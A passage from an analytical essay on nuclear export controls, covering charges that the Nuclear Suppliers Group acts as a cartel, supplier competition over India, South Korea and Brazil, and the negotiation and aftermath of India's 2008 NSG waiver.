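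The founders did think about money, however. France was willing to harmonise export rules to avoid "distortions between the supplier countries caused by a desire to gain commercial advantage". It feared losing orders to a less careful seller, the fear shown in the table above, though its wording sounds like the language of a cartel. Britain wanted guidelines that would not burden its nuclear industry unnecessarily or affect its own status as a nuclear-weapon state. Several members worried about looking like a cartel, and after leaks to the press this worry helped persuade them to publish the guidelines.

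The charge that the controls protect sales is strongest in the case of new producers. Under the suppliers' practice, a state that already enriches uranium can buy more equipment for it, while a state that doesn't will find it very hard to start. This has a good security reason, since another plant adds less danger in a country that already has one. But the practice also shields existing sellers of reactor fuel from competition, whatever the suppliers intend. Joining the NSG does not change this much. The United States worked to bring capable outsiders such as Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa into the group. Their admission made them follow the same export rules, but it did not help states that had nothing to export yet.

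### India and South Korea as buyers

India's nuclear purchases in the 1950s show how competition between suppliers can help the buyer. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. The Indians then kept the Americans uncertain about what the Soviets had promised, and did the same with the Western suppliers. In 1951 a British official feared that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor, which was better than the French design and gave India more control.

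American companies built India's first nuclear power stations, and the reprocessing plant where India first separated plutonium in 1964 used American technology. India refused to put its imports under international safeguards and got bilateral arrangements with the sellers instead. Each sale made sense to the government that made it. Washington and Moscow also each feared that the other would do too little to keep India from getting the bomb, so each could believe that selling was the safer course. This fear, which the two-supplier example leaves out, makes restraint even harder.

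South Korea started the same way. In the 1960s, suppliers from Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and the United States offered it nuclear power plants. The British reactors ran on natural uranium, which would have made South Korea less dependent on American enriched fuel. The Americans won through Export-Import Bank credit and political pressure, neither of which was a security policy.

After 1969 South Korea began to want a weapons option because President Nixon was reducing American forces in Asia. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, worried that the exporters' "competitive zeal to make a sale" would lead them to neglect safeguards. The United States first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, but dropped the idea when it saw that the offer gave South Korea leverage. It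 then turned to the sellers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if somebody compensated it. Canada threatened to deny South Korea its reactors unless the French deal was cancelled, and the United States threatened to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

This case supports the security explanation better than any other in Gheorghe's article. South Korea wanted the plant for weapons, and the suppliers pressed it to give up the plant in exchange for reactors. France demanded compensation because refusing the sale earned it nothing, though the demand could also suggest a cartel, since cartel members sometimes pay each other for lost orders. American policy was less consistent than this suggests, because the United States also helped South Korea build a laboratory, outside safeguards, where South Korean scientists experimented with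 enrichment. The laboratory could not produce enough material for a bomb.

### West Germany's sale to Brazil

In June 1975, while the suppliers were still negotiating their guidelines, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor and had hoped for more orders. American policy barred Westinghouse from offering enrichment or reprocessing plants, and Washington pressed the West German government to drop them from the deal. Many Germans suspected that the Americans were using diplomacy to recover the business they had lost.

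The suspicion was reasonable, because the security rule also served American commercial interests. The fuel plants were the part of the package that could lead to a bomb and the part that no American company could match. Under a common rule against selling them, suppliers would have competed only on reactors, which suited Westinghouse. A security rule can favour particular sellers even when the people who wrote it are sincere, because it removes the advantage of whoever was willing to offer the most dangerous product.

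West Germany and France both opposed joining the suppliers' group at first, but gave way under pressure from Washington and Moscow. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, counts Brazil among the latecomers that met coordinated discipline from suppliers, unlike India, which had bought while suppliers were still competing. This seems right for the sensitive plants. But Brazil also completed only one of the eight reactors in the next fifty years, and Washington's main objection was not to the reactors. Brazil's debt crisis in the 1980s is a more likely reason they were not built. South Korea's programme also began slowly in the 1950s, even though several suppliers were keen to help, because the country was poor and recovering from a war. A failed or late nuclear programme is therefore weak evidence that suppliers held the buyer back.

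### The cryogenic engines

The missile case that Indians remember best began in 1991, when India's space agency signed a contract with Glavkosmos, a Soviet and later Russian state company that sold space technology abroad. India was to get cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to build its own. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more push per kilogram than other propellants, so space agencies use them in the upper stages that carry heavy satellites to high orbits.

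In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both sides of the deal. Nayan and Kolås describe these sanctions as the most famous of many missile-related curbs on India. Neither India nor Russia was a member of the MTCR at the time, so Washington was using American law to apply the group's standards to two countries that had never agreed to them. In 1993 Russia accepted a revised deal, under which it would deliver finished engines but not the technology to make them. India flew the Russian engines while it developed its own, which first put a satellite in orbit in January 2014.

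Indian accounts often treat this as a commercial dispute. They say American and European companies had bid for the same order at much higher prices, and that Washington punished the winner. They add that the engine was of little use for weapons. Liquid hydrogen boils away unless kept extremely cold, so an army cannot keep a missile fuelled with it and ready to fire.

The United States argued that the engines fell into Category I, and India was building ballistic missiles as well as satellite launchers. Washington was probably also thinking of Russia, whose rocket industry was desperate for foreign money after the Soviet collapse. A first sale of this kind would have made later sales to other buyers harder to stop.

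The rival bids would weaken the security explanation if they had included the manufacturing technology, because the United States would then have objected to a Russian sale of something its own company was offering. Even then, the US government might not have licensed the company's export. Russia kept the order for the engines, which counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that the United States objected in order to win the order for an American company.

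Denying India the engine technology may still have had a longer-term commercial motive. India had to spend some twenty years developing an engine before it could launch heavy satellites entirely on its own rockets, which made it a weaker competitor in the launch business during that time. If the engine really had little military value, the refusal mainly delayed a new producer. That makes the affair a better example for the critics than most nuclear cases, where the refused plant could have made material for a bomb. The policy also had limited effect, since India built the engine anyway.

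### What the refusal figures leave out

Suppliers often answer the cartel charge with statistics. Reitmann points out that the exports EU countries denied in 2020 came to only 0.03% of their total exports, and considers this enough to disprove the claim that controls hinder development. The figure is so small mainly because total exports include cars, medicines, wine and machinery that no supplier group controls. If nuclear goods made up a thousandth of exports, governments could refuse 30% of them and still be denying only 0.03% of the total.

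A more useful figure would compare refusals with applications for the same kind of goods, and would separate the buyers. The rules exist to deny goods to states with uninspected nuclear plants, but refusals to many NPT parties under full safeguards would support the critics. Measuring by value can also mislead, because refusing a cheap valve or pump may delay a whole plant but barely change the statistics.

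Even good figures on refusals would leave out applications that were never made. A company that expects a refusal will not spend money preparing a bid, and a buyer that has been refused informally may look elsewhere or give up. Governments stopped the sale of the French plant to South Korea through diplomacy, for example, so a count of rejected licences would not have included it. Leaving out deterred applications could make the controls look milder than they are, whether or not the buyers were honest, but the critics cannot simply assume that there were many.

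The missing applications also hide some of the controls' security successes. If a government stops looking for a reprocessing plant because it knows that nobody will sell one, the controls have worked, but no refusal is recorded. Suppliers therefore cannot prove their openness by citing a low refusal rate, because the rate would also be low if they were very strict.

### Why rivals worked together

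The main partners in the early NSG were the United States and the Soviet Union, even though allies can agree more easily than rivals. Gheorghe attributes their cooperation to an easing of their rivalry. While the rivalry was intense, from 1945 to 1974, each had reasons to undermine the other's controls, and seven states acquired nuclear weapons. During the calmer years from 1975 to 1990, the two cooperated, and only two more states acquired them. After 1991 the United States had no equal rival and could press suppliers. The number of nuclear-armed states stayed the same, because North Korea built a bomb and South Africa gave up its own. Gheorghe expects the controls to weaken as power spreads among more countries again.

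The timing fits Gheorghe's theory, but it fits others too. In a review of her article, Early (2020) argues that the decline could instead reflect the growth of treaties and norms against nuclear weapons, from the NPT to the nuclear-weapon-free zones. Suppliers may also have learned from India's 1974 test which exports were dangerous, something they did not fully understand in the 1950s. In that case they would not go back to selling enrichment plants freely just because great-power relations got worse. Early thinks that only a sharp rise in such sales over the following ten to twenty years would show that Gheorghe is right and her rivals are wrong.

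Learning cannot explain all of the change in the 1970s. France knew about India's test and still hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. It took pressure to stop the South Korean sale. Money may not have been the only reason for such offers. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines French, Canadian and West German exports to Asia in those years and stresses what each government thought it was entitled to do as a supplier with its own nuclear history.

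The superpowers had political reasons for selling nuclear technology. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) see each superpower as the head of a hierarchy of weaker states, and argue that the two influenced each other's conduct by shaming, outbidding and, later, cooperating. American offers to India in the 1950s look like outbidding, since Washington feared that India would turn to Moscow. Sales made for this reason would not be driven by profit, and an agreement to stop them would not be a cartel in the ordinary sense.

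Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the critics' view with the suppliers'. Using a game-theoretic model, they argue that the superpowers had to collude, as members of a cartel would, to coerce some states. Because coercion takes many resources, it was feasible only because most states gave up the bomb voluntarily in return for the benefits of the NPT. Coe and Vaynman support this argument with evidence of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They conclude that the system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect that earlier studies had doubted.

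*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) explains that collusion let each superpower share the burden of enforcement and kept the other from exploiting it. If Washington alone had pressured an ally, Moscow could have taken advantage of the quarrel. One contributor, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, thinks the theory leaves out too much of the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the point when the two arsenals became roughly equal and both sides wanted stability in Europe. His objection is to the explanation for the collusion and doesn't challenge the claim that it happened.

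If Coe and Vaynman are right, the suppliers depend on the states that keep the bargain voluntarily. Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum, notes that a state is more willing to do without nuclear weapons if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting them. An exception for a nuclear-armed state could weaken that expectation among its neighbours.

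## How India obtained its exemption, 2005 to 2008

The United States had done more than any other country to keep nuclear goods from states that would not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. In 2005 it set out to win an exception for India. President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the outline of a deal that July, but they needed more than three years to get it approved. The US Congress had to change American law, the IAEA's board had to approve an inspection agreement, and all 45 governments then in the NSG had to agree to exempt India from the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards. Singh also had to stay in power while opponents on the left and right said he was giving away too much.

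### The exchange of July 2005

The *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005) announced a "global partnership" between the two countries that included the nuclear deal. The Congressional Research Service highlighted its statement that India, "as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should get the same benefits as other such states. This wording let Bush treat India much like a nuclear power without calling it a nuclear-weapon state. He promised that he would ask Congress to amend the law and would persuade American allies to make an exception in the NSG's guidelines.

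In return, India agreed to "assume the same responsibilities and practices" as leading nuclear countries such as the United States, according to the statement as quoted in Farooq's *Joining the Club*. It would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and sign an additional protocol. It did not offer to join the NPT, to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, or to stop producing material for bombs. Its promise to adopt the same practices did not commit it to full-scope safeguards either, since the United States does not accept inspections of its own weapons plants.

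### Which reactors India would open

The two leaders announced India's plan for separating its civil and military programmes on 2 March 2006. India would open eight more power reactors to inspectors, bringing the total to 14 of 22, including some still under construction, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would raise the share of reactor capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65% by 2014, according to the text in Outlook India's *India's Separation Plan*.

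India would keep inspectors out of the other eight power reactors and two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, a type that can make more plutonium than it uses. India said the breeder technology was still at the research stage. It did agree to shut down CIRUS in 2010. That Canadian-supplied reactor had made the plutonium for the 1974 test.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) explained that India's weapons work, unlike that of other nuclear-armed states, had grown out of a power programme, so it was hard to say which plants were purely civil. India would weigh national security in choosing which plants to open to inspectors and when, a choice it called "solely an Indian determination". It also kept the sole right to decide which future reactors counted as civil. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, expected India to build all its new power reactors on the civil side, so that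 inspectors would eventually cover about 90% of its facilities, but India had not promised this.

### The Hyde Act and the bilateral agreement

With the Hyde Act of December 2006, Congress agreed to change the law but attached conditions, which *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni 2008) describes as strict requirements meant to soften the exemption's effect on non-proliferation. American trade had to stop if India tested a nuclear weapon, unless the president intervened. Kimball (2008), who directed the Arms Control Association and strongly opposed the deal, adds that US law and policy, and the American reading of the bilateral agreement, ruled out enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology for India's national facilities.

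The two governments finished that bilateral agreement, usually called the 123 agreement after the section of American law that requires one, in July 2007. According to Srivastava, the United States kept its right to end cooperation after an Indian test, but a joint body would have 12 months to consider whether the test justified doing so. The United States also gave assurances about India's fuel supply. These later embarrassed Singh, whose opponents accused him of implying that foreign fuel would keep coming even after a test. In January 2008 the Bush administration told a House committee that the assurances were not meant to "insulate India against the consequences" of a nuclear test, and asked the committee to keep that answer confidential.

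Singh had repeatedly assured parliament that India remained free to test. Bidwai (2008), in *INDIA/US*, writes that Singh staked his political reputation on the deal, and that India's communist parties withdrew their support from his coalition over it. His weak position at home probably helped him abroad, because other governments had good reason to believe him when he said he could not accept more conditions.

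### The IAEA's inspection agreement

India sent its separation plan to the IAEA on 25 July 2008, and the agency's board approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August. In the IAEA's published text, India agrees to use everything the agreement covers only for peaceful purposes, and the agency agrees to inspect it. The agreement follows an older model for inspecting particular plants instead of a whole country. According to the agency's note to its board, reprinted by the Assam Times, India asked for an "umbrella agreement" that would cover each facility once India notified the agency of it.

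The annex that should have listed the facilities was still blank when the board met. *IAEA/India* (2008), a leaked confidential cable from the U.S. Mission in Vienna, records that Austria, speaking also for Costa Rica, the Netherlands and Norway, complained about this "empty shell". The four countries also objected to a passage about "corrective measures" that India might take if foreign suppliers cut off its fuel. The agreement did not define these measures, so India might have claimed a right to take reactors out of inspection. Kimball thinks the agreement rules that out, because it follows IAEA rules that make the safeguards indefinite, but he notes that India's government had suggested otherwise to parliament.

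The board nevertheless approved the agreement by consensus, after a personal appeal by the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei. Most speakers supported it, though most countries also urged India to join the NPT and the CTBT. Pakistan welcomed the agreement as a precedent for states outside the NPT, while Iraq insisted that it must not become one for Israel. Ten states had broader reservations, and Ireland said it would have abstained in a vote. The sceptics had little reason to demand a vote, since they would have lost. Austria made clear that by consenting it was not endorsing the NSG waiver, which any one of the sceptics could block.

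### What the six holdouts wanted

The United States drafted the waiver and showed it to India before the other NSG members saw it. A paragraph in one early version called on India to accept full-scope safeguards eventually. Bidwai quotes the political scientist Achin Vanaik, who says India objected and got the paragraph removed. The NSG discussed the draft in Vienna on 21 and 22 August 2008 and failed to agree.

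Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to the exemption. Their joint opening statement, published in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'* (Varadarajan, 2008), recognised India's need for energy and said that their amendments would not hinder peaceful cooperation. The six drew these amendments from Security Council resolutions, members' own laws and existing supply agreements. The United States was in an awkward position because its own Hyde Act already contained some of the conditions it was asking them to drop.

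Up to 20 states proposed about 50 amendments in total. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said eight states were working together. They included Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which did not join the statement of the six.

The hardest question was what should happen if India tested again. Some members wanted nuclear trade to end at once, while others would have accepted a more explicit duty to consult than the guidelines already contained. The six wanted supplies to end automatically. In *Last-ditch talks on to avert NSG dead-end* (Varadarajan, 2008), one of their diplomats explained that the group was granting the exemption because of India's commitments, so the exemption should lapse if India stopped keeping them.

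India refused because Singh had promised parliament that the country could still test. Indian officials also worried that China, Pakistan or the United States might resume testing, in which case India might want to retest weapon designs that it had tested only once, in 1998. Srivastava says that India was prepared to explain its decision to the NSG if it tested, and to let the members decide whether to keep trading with it, but would not accept a penalty in advance.

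The six also wanted to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology, which India could copy for its military plants even if inspectors watched the imported equipment. India replied that Bush had promised full cooperation. The members had been arguing for years about tighter rules on these technologies for all buyers, and some suggested leaving the technologies out of the waiver until the members settled that argument.

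The third demand was a periodic review of whether India was keeping its promises. Vanaik thought India could possibly accept this, though Singh would find it hard to persuade the opposition. Other members preferred to judge India's conduct for themselves, so that the group's view would not bind them.

New Zealand also wanted India to sign an additional protocol, but Goff said that his country's proposals did not require India to join the NPT or the CTBT. India even objected to a sentence restating the group's belief that all countries should join the NPT, though the sentence would have bound nobody. *Conditions mooted for Indian nuclear waiver* (Varadarajan 2008) cites a western European diplomat who said that none of the objectors opposed an exemption as such. Once they had conceded that, they were bargaining over its terms, and a veto became harder to justify.

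### Pressure on the capitals

India and the United States had long been preparing governments for this decision. Singh's special envoy, Shyam Saran, visited Dublin in October 2006, and Ireland's foreign minister told the Irish parliament that he had raised concerns with Saran about the effect on the NPT (Oireachtas, 2006). In August 2008 American and British diplomats went together to the Portuguese foreign ministry to ask for its support, according to *Portugal Supports Draft Exception Text for India* (U.S. Embassy in Lisbon, 2008).

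After the August meeting failed, Washington became blunter. On 28 August the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, called in envoys of the six and told them that "non-proliferation bureaucrats" in Vienna were out of touch with their political leaders, and that there would be no waiver if they insisted on "the gold standard", according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *NSG 'hawks' deal blow to India-US agreement* (2008). He urged them to make "a strategic and political choice", because India's shaky coalition could not accept major conditions. In effect, he wanted their leaders to consider their relations with India and the United States, not only the standards of the NPT.

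Time was also short. Congress planned to adjourn on 26 September, ahead of the November elections, and Squassoni writes that neither Bush's successor nor Singh's was likely to push such an unpopular deal very hard. Indian officials said they would not come back for a third meeting. The holdouts could therefore have stopped the deal by delaying it, but Washington and New Delhi would both have blamed any country that did so.

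France and Russia made the holdouts' task harder. Both had negotiated preliminary nuclear agreements with India in 2007. Srivastava says France was to build six reactors under these agreements and Russia four. Both countries supported the waiver, but they objected to an automatic end to trade because they did not want a committee to decide for them when to stop trading. A diplomat from one of the six holdouts admitted that the big suppliers opposed an automatic end more than India did.

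Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote in August that he found it "incomprehensible" that the administration might accept an NSG waiver with few or none of the Hyde Act's conditions. Squassoni points out that such a waiver would let foreign companies trade more freely with India than American companies could. On 2 September Berman published the administration's confidential answers about fuel supply and nuclear testing. When the NSG met again two days later, Ireland, New Zealand and others asked why the group should require less than American policy did.

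### Mukherjee's statement and paragraph 3

After the first day of the second meeting, 4 September, the Americans warned the Indian delegation that the opposition was strong and that it should be ready to compromise. Germany, which chaired the NSG, had already suggested a solution. *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports that Germany had been asking India for a declaration of its non-proliferation policy for at least a month. India first tried the idea in a private letter to the German foreign minister, who liked it, and the Germans proposed sending something similar to every member.

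India released the declaration on 5 September in the name of its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee 2008) reaffirmed a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Mukherjee promised that India would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology and would sign an additional protocol for its civil plants. He also called for the worldwide elimination of nuclear weapons by a fixed date. An Indian official told Varadarajan that if a member later questioned India's conduct, India could use this call to ask why that member was not supporting disarmament.

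The statement contained almost no new commitments. *India Gets NSG Waiver* (Lewis, 2008) called its passage on testing little more than standard boilerplate, but one European diplomat described the statement as the turning point. India had now addressed its promises to the group itself, and sceptical governments had something to show their voters. The six welcomed the statement but wanted more, because a voluntary declaration carried less force than a text the NSG had agreed.

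India refused to make the declaration a formal part of the decision. Norway, the Netherlands and others then suggested mentioning it at the start of paragraph 3, just before the list of permitted sales. The revised American draft in Outlook India's *The New US Proposal* already began this paragraph with "Based on the commitments and actions above", and the negotiators added "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". The holdouts could now say that the waiver was linked to a specific, dated promise not to test, while India could say that it had only repeated what it was already doing.

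Argentina and Brazil added another phrase, "and without prejudice to national positions thereon". They did not want to imply that they considered limits on enrichment and reprocessing sales a non-proliferation measure, since both hoped to have the full fuel cycle themselves. Indian officials liked the phrase because they thought it weakened the link to India's promises. But it protects the positions of critics such as New Zealand as much as those of India's supporters.

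### The last night

India approved a final draft shortly before 11.30 pm on 5 September, but several members still objected. In *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, Varadarajan (2008) cites an Indian official who said the holdouts would be a problem as long as they stayed together, but none of them "wanted to be the last man standing". So the Americans and Indians lobbied them one by one. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned foreign officials, and a European diplomat said several countries had been "leaned on at the highest levels".

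The Netherlands and Norway had already dropped their objections once the text mentioned Mukherjee's statement, and Switzerland gave way by about one in the morning. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. Srivastava lists Japan among the waiver's strong supporters, but Varadarajan (2008), in *Why China did what it did at NSG*, puts it among the last five to agree.

China was another of the five, and its aims are hard to establish. Its foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said he was shocked by reports of obstruction and that China had settled its policy long before. India's national security adviser said China had promised not to be a problem and then sided with the sceptics. A diplomat from the six told Varadarajan that China hoped the six would delay the waiver until India walked away, and that they would be blamed for it. A European diplomat thought instead that the Chinese were annoyed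 because the Americans had not consulted them.

The Chinese delegates' conduct that night fits either account. They quietly supported some of the six's proposals, and suggested wording that might have let "other States", meaning Pakistan, ask for a similar waiver. Nearly every member, including the six, rejected that wording. Late in the evening the Chinese delegates asked for an adjournment to get instructions from Beijing, and around midnight the two senior delegates left. Several writers mention a telephone call from Bush to President Hu Jintao, but Varadarajan (2008), writing on the last morning in *NSG Update @ 1050 on Saturday*, could trace the report of the call only to one Indian television channel.

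A few hours before the group adopted the waiver, China told India that it would agree. Whatever China had wanted, it was not willing to block the waiver alone, and neither were Austria, Ireland or New Zealand. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, one diplomat said that the members greeted the decision with complete silence.

### What the waiver permits and what it asks

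The IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) contains the adopted text of the waiver, which is about two pages long. Paragraph 3(a) permits trigger-list sales to India's inspected civil plants, and 3(b) permits dual-use sales, but no member has to sell anything. All other conditions in the guidelines still apply. The waiver does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state or mention its weapons.

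Paragraph 2 lists what India had done or promised:

- separating its civil plants and declaring them to the IAEA;
- negotiating the safeguards agreement;
- committing to an additional protocol for the civil plants;
- not transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it;
- setting up effective national export controls;
- matching its export lists to the NSG's and following the group's guidelines;
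- continuing its test moratorium and working towards a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

The text describes these as steps India has "voluntarily taken", but India had taken only some of them and promised the others. It had not yet concluded an additional protocol, for instance. The treaty on bomb material did not exist, and until it did, India could go on producing that material.

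The three main demands of the six survived only in a weaker form:

| Subject | What the six wanted | What the waiver provides |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian test | An automatic end to trade | Members must meet if any one of them thinks consultation necessary, but need consensus to act |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | No sales to India | The existing guidelines, which urge restraint in sales to any country |
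| India's promises | Periodic review | Members report approved trigger-list sales at each plenary and consult on "all aspects" of the decision |

Squassoni calls the dozen final changes superficial. This slightly understates the change to the consultation rules, because the earlier draft did not oblige members to meet when one of them raised a concern. But it is a fair description of the changes on enrichment and reprocessing, where the waiver only repeats rules that already applied.

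During the talks, other members did assure the holdouts, outside the text, that nobody currently intended to sell India such technology, and Ireland put this on record in its national statement. The NSG was also negotiating stricter rules that might limit these sales to NPT parties, which would exclude India. The Arms Control Association reports that the prospect of such a rule helped the United States persuade members to accept a waiver without a ban.

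India also made concessions on its relationship with the group. It had wanted to take part in decisions about future guidelines, but paragraph 4 only asks the chair to consult it. The members also changed "partnership" with India to "cooperation" at the request of the six, who did not want to call a state outside the NPT a partner. India did keep a sentence saying that consultation would help it apply new rules effectively, which it can cite if the members change the guidelines without consulting it.

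### What would follow an Indian test

The exemption does not specify what happens if India ends its moratorium on nuclear testing. Under paragraph 3(e), any member that thinks "circumstances have arisen which require consultations" can require the others to meet. They would then act under paragraph 16 of the group's guidelines, which covers nuclear tests and breaches of safeguards. Srivastava explains that the members would decide by consensus whether to end cooperation.

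The holdouts and several other members understood the waiver to depend on the moratorium. In a national statement after the decision, New Zealand said it expected the exemption to "become null and void" if India tested. Japan said "the logical consequence is to terminate trade", and Ireland made a similar statement. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2008), in *On the Adoption of the "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India"*, later wrote that the group had granted the waiver on the condition that India keep its commitments. Germany also expected India to take further steps towards disarmament. According to Varadarajan, the national statements are in the group's internal records but are not part of the waiver.

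India's government called the same decision a "clean waiver" in a statement published by the Indian Embassy in Washington. On the government's reading, the moratorium is voluntary, Mukherjee's statement created no new obligation, and the members have agreed on no penalty. If some members tried to end the exemption after a test, a single friendly supplier could block this by withholding consent.

The wording and the history of the talks support India's position that the exemption would not lapse automatically. The six holdouts asked for an automatic lapse, called it their "absolute bottom line", and then accepted a text without it. They have a stronger case that the moratorium was one of the reasons for the decision, because paragraph 3 opens with that statement.

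The waiver also changed the effect of the consensus rule. Any member could have blocked the exemption before it was granted on 6 September 2008, and any member has since been able to block its withdrawal. But each government can still stop its own fuel exports without asking the others. Kimball expected that all members would be under pressure to do so immediately after an Indian nuclear test. Japan, New Zealand and the United States probably would stop, but France and Russia had just refused to commit themselves in advance. Lewis worried that India and members of the group each believed they had got what they needed, and that one side was wrong.

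### The vote in Congress

Bush sent the bilateral agreement to Congress on 10 September. The Hyde Act required lawmakers to wait 30 days before voting, but their leaders agreed to move faster. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September. Senators rejected an amendment that would have spelled out an American policy of ending trade if India tested a nuclear device. The bill's managers said it was unnecessary, and one of them, Richard Lugar, said that "if India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over." The Senate then approved the agreement by 86 to 13 on 1 October.

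Berman introduced the House resolution despite his earlier objections. In exchange, Rice promised that the United States would give its "highest priority" to getting the NSG to ban enrichment and reprocessing exports to states outside the NPT. India regarded this as reopening the deal. In February 2009 its foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, protested that such a ban would contradict the bilateral agreement, which could later be amended to permit these sales, as The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver* reports.

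## Whether the exemption was a sound bargain or a broken rule

Supporters of the 2008 exemption often compare it with what India would have done outside every rule, while critics tend to ask how much the 1992 rule was worth once it had an exception. India has now traded under the exemption for eighteen years, long enough to check most of what each side predicted.

### Four verdicts

By 2008 India could build reactors, separate plutonium and enrich uranium without help. Thirty-four years of refusing it nuclear exports had not persuaded it to give up its weapons, and nobody seriously expected it to join the NPT without them. Supporters of the exemption conclude that the choice was between India following some rules and following none. The exemption got India to follow the group's export rules and let inspectors into most of its power reactors, neither of which it had a treaty duty to do. According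 to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017), the major suppliers believe that the NSG cannot stay effective unless it includes every state with nuclear weapons and sensitive technology. The Arms Control Association's *Seizing the Moment* acknowledged the doubts about the deal but saw a chance to work with India and Pakistan on protecting their bomb material from theft.

Non-proliferation critics objected that India had built and kept the bomb, yet received much the same access to nuclear trade as states that had complied with the NPT. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in testimony that July that a special inspection agreement for India broke the principle of non-discrimination. The only exception he accepted was the privilege the NPT itself gives five states. Critics also warned that imported uranium would let India use more of its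 own for weapons.

Pakistan objects mainly that the exemption covers only India. Like India, Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, never signed the NPT, needs electricity and accepts inspections of its imported reactors. The NSG could have set conditions that any such state might try to meet, and Washington at first considered asking for that. But *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell to India, then insisted on an exception for India alone. The Pakistani analyst Sial (2016) argues in *Politics of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the suppliers gained almost nothing for non-proliferation, since India kept making bomb material and stayed out of the CTBT. Jaffer (2019), in *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal*, describes the civil trade as cover for strengthening India against China.

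Indian critics thought their country had conceded too much. Once most of India's reactors ran on foreign fuel, a nuclear test would put that fuel at risk, so India would find it harder to end its voluntary moratorium on testing. This mattered most to people who doubted India's weapons. K. Santhanam, who had helped to run the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that the hydrogen bomb had largely failed. Indian officials denied this. If he was right, India might one day want to test the design again. The communist parties worried more that the deal would tie India's foreign policy to Washington's.

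### Tests and inspections

India has kept its moratorium on nuclear testing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) still relies on the 1998 tests for evidence of how powerful India's warheads are. But the exemption probably deserves only a little of the credit. India had already gone ten years without testing when it got the exemption, and Pakistan, which got no exemption, has not tested since 1998 either. In August 2016 Pakistan proposed a bilateral agreement not to test, which India rejected, according to Sial. India has also kept its promise not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology, as far as outsiders know, but it had no record of selling such technology before 2008.

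India also kept its promise to put 14 reactors under IAEA safeguards by 2014. The last two, at Narora, were added on 12 December 2014, according to the facility list in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. India has since gone further, and by August 2020 the list had 29 entries, including six more reactors at Kakrapar, Kudankulam and Rajasthan and a fuel plant at Kota.

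The exemption does seem to have led India to open more reactors to inspectors. The Kakrapar and Rajasthan reactors are Indian designs, so India could have kept inspectors out of them. But India is allowed to use imported uranium only in inspected plants, so it had a reason to open new reactors that its own mines could not easily supply. Eight power reactors, with about 2,400 megawatts (MW) of capacity, remain closed to inspectors. India's total capacity is about 8,780 MW, based on figures from CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. Inspectors therefore cover about 73% of it, compared with the 65% India had promised.

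The inspections provide less assurance than that figure suggests. In a state without nuclear weapons, inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons. India openly makes weapons from its own material, so inspectors can only confirm that it does not use the inspected plants to make them. The Government of India (2024) has also told parliament that the safeguards agreement has "adequate provisions" for ending inspections at a facility. Sceptical governments feared something like this in 2008, although India does not appear to have withdrawn a working reactor from inspection.

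The additional protocol took longer, with India signing it in 2009 and bringing it into force in July 2014. It deals mostly with reports on exports and omits inspectors' right under the model protocol to visit undeclared places. India has kept its promise to conclude a protocol, but the IAEA learns much less from it than from most others.

### Uranium and warheads

Uranium imports could help India's weapons programme without any cheating. Before 2008, India's mines had to supply both its civil reactors and its weapons programme, and they did not produce enough. Every tonne India imports for an inspected reactor frees a tonne of its own for a reactor that nobody inspects.

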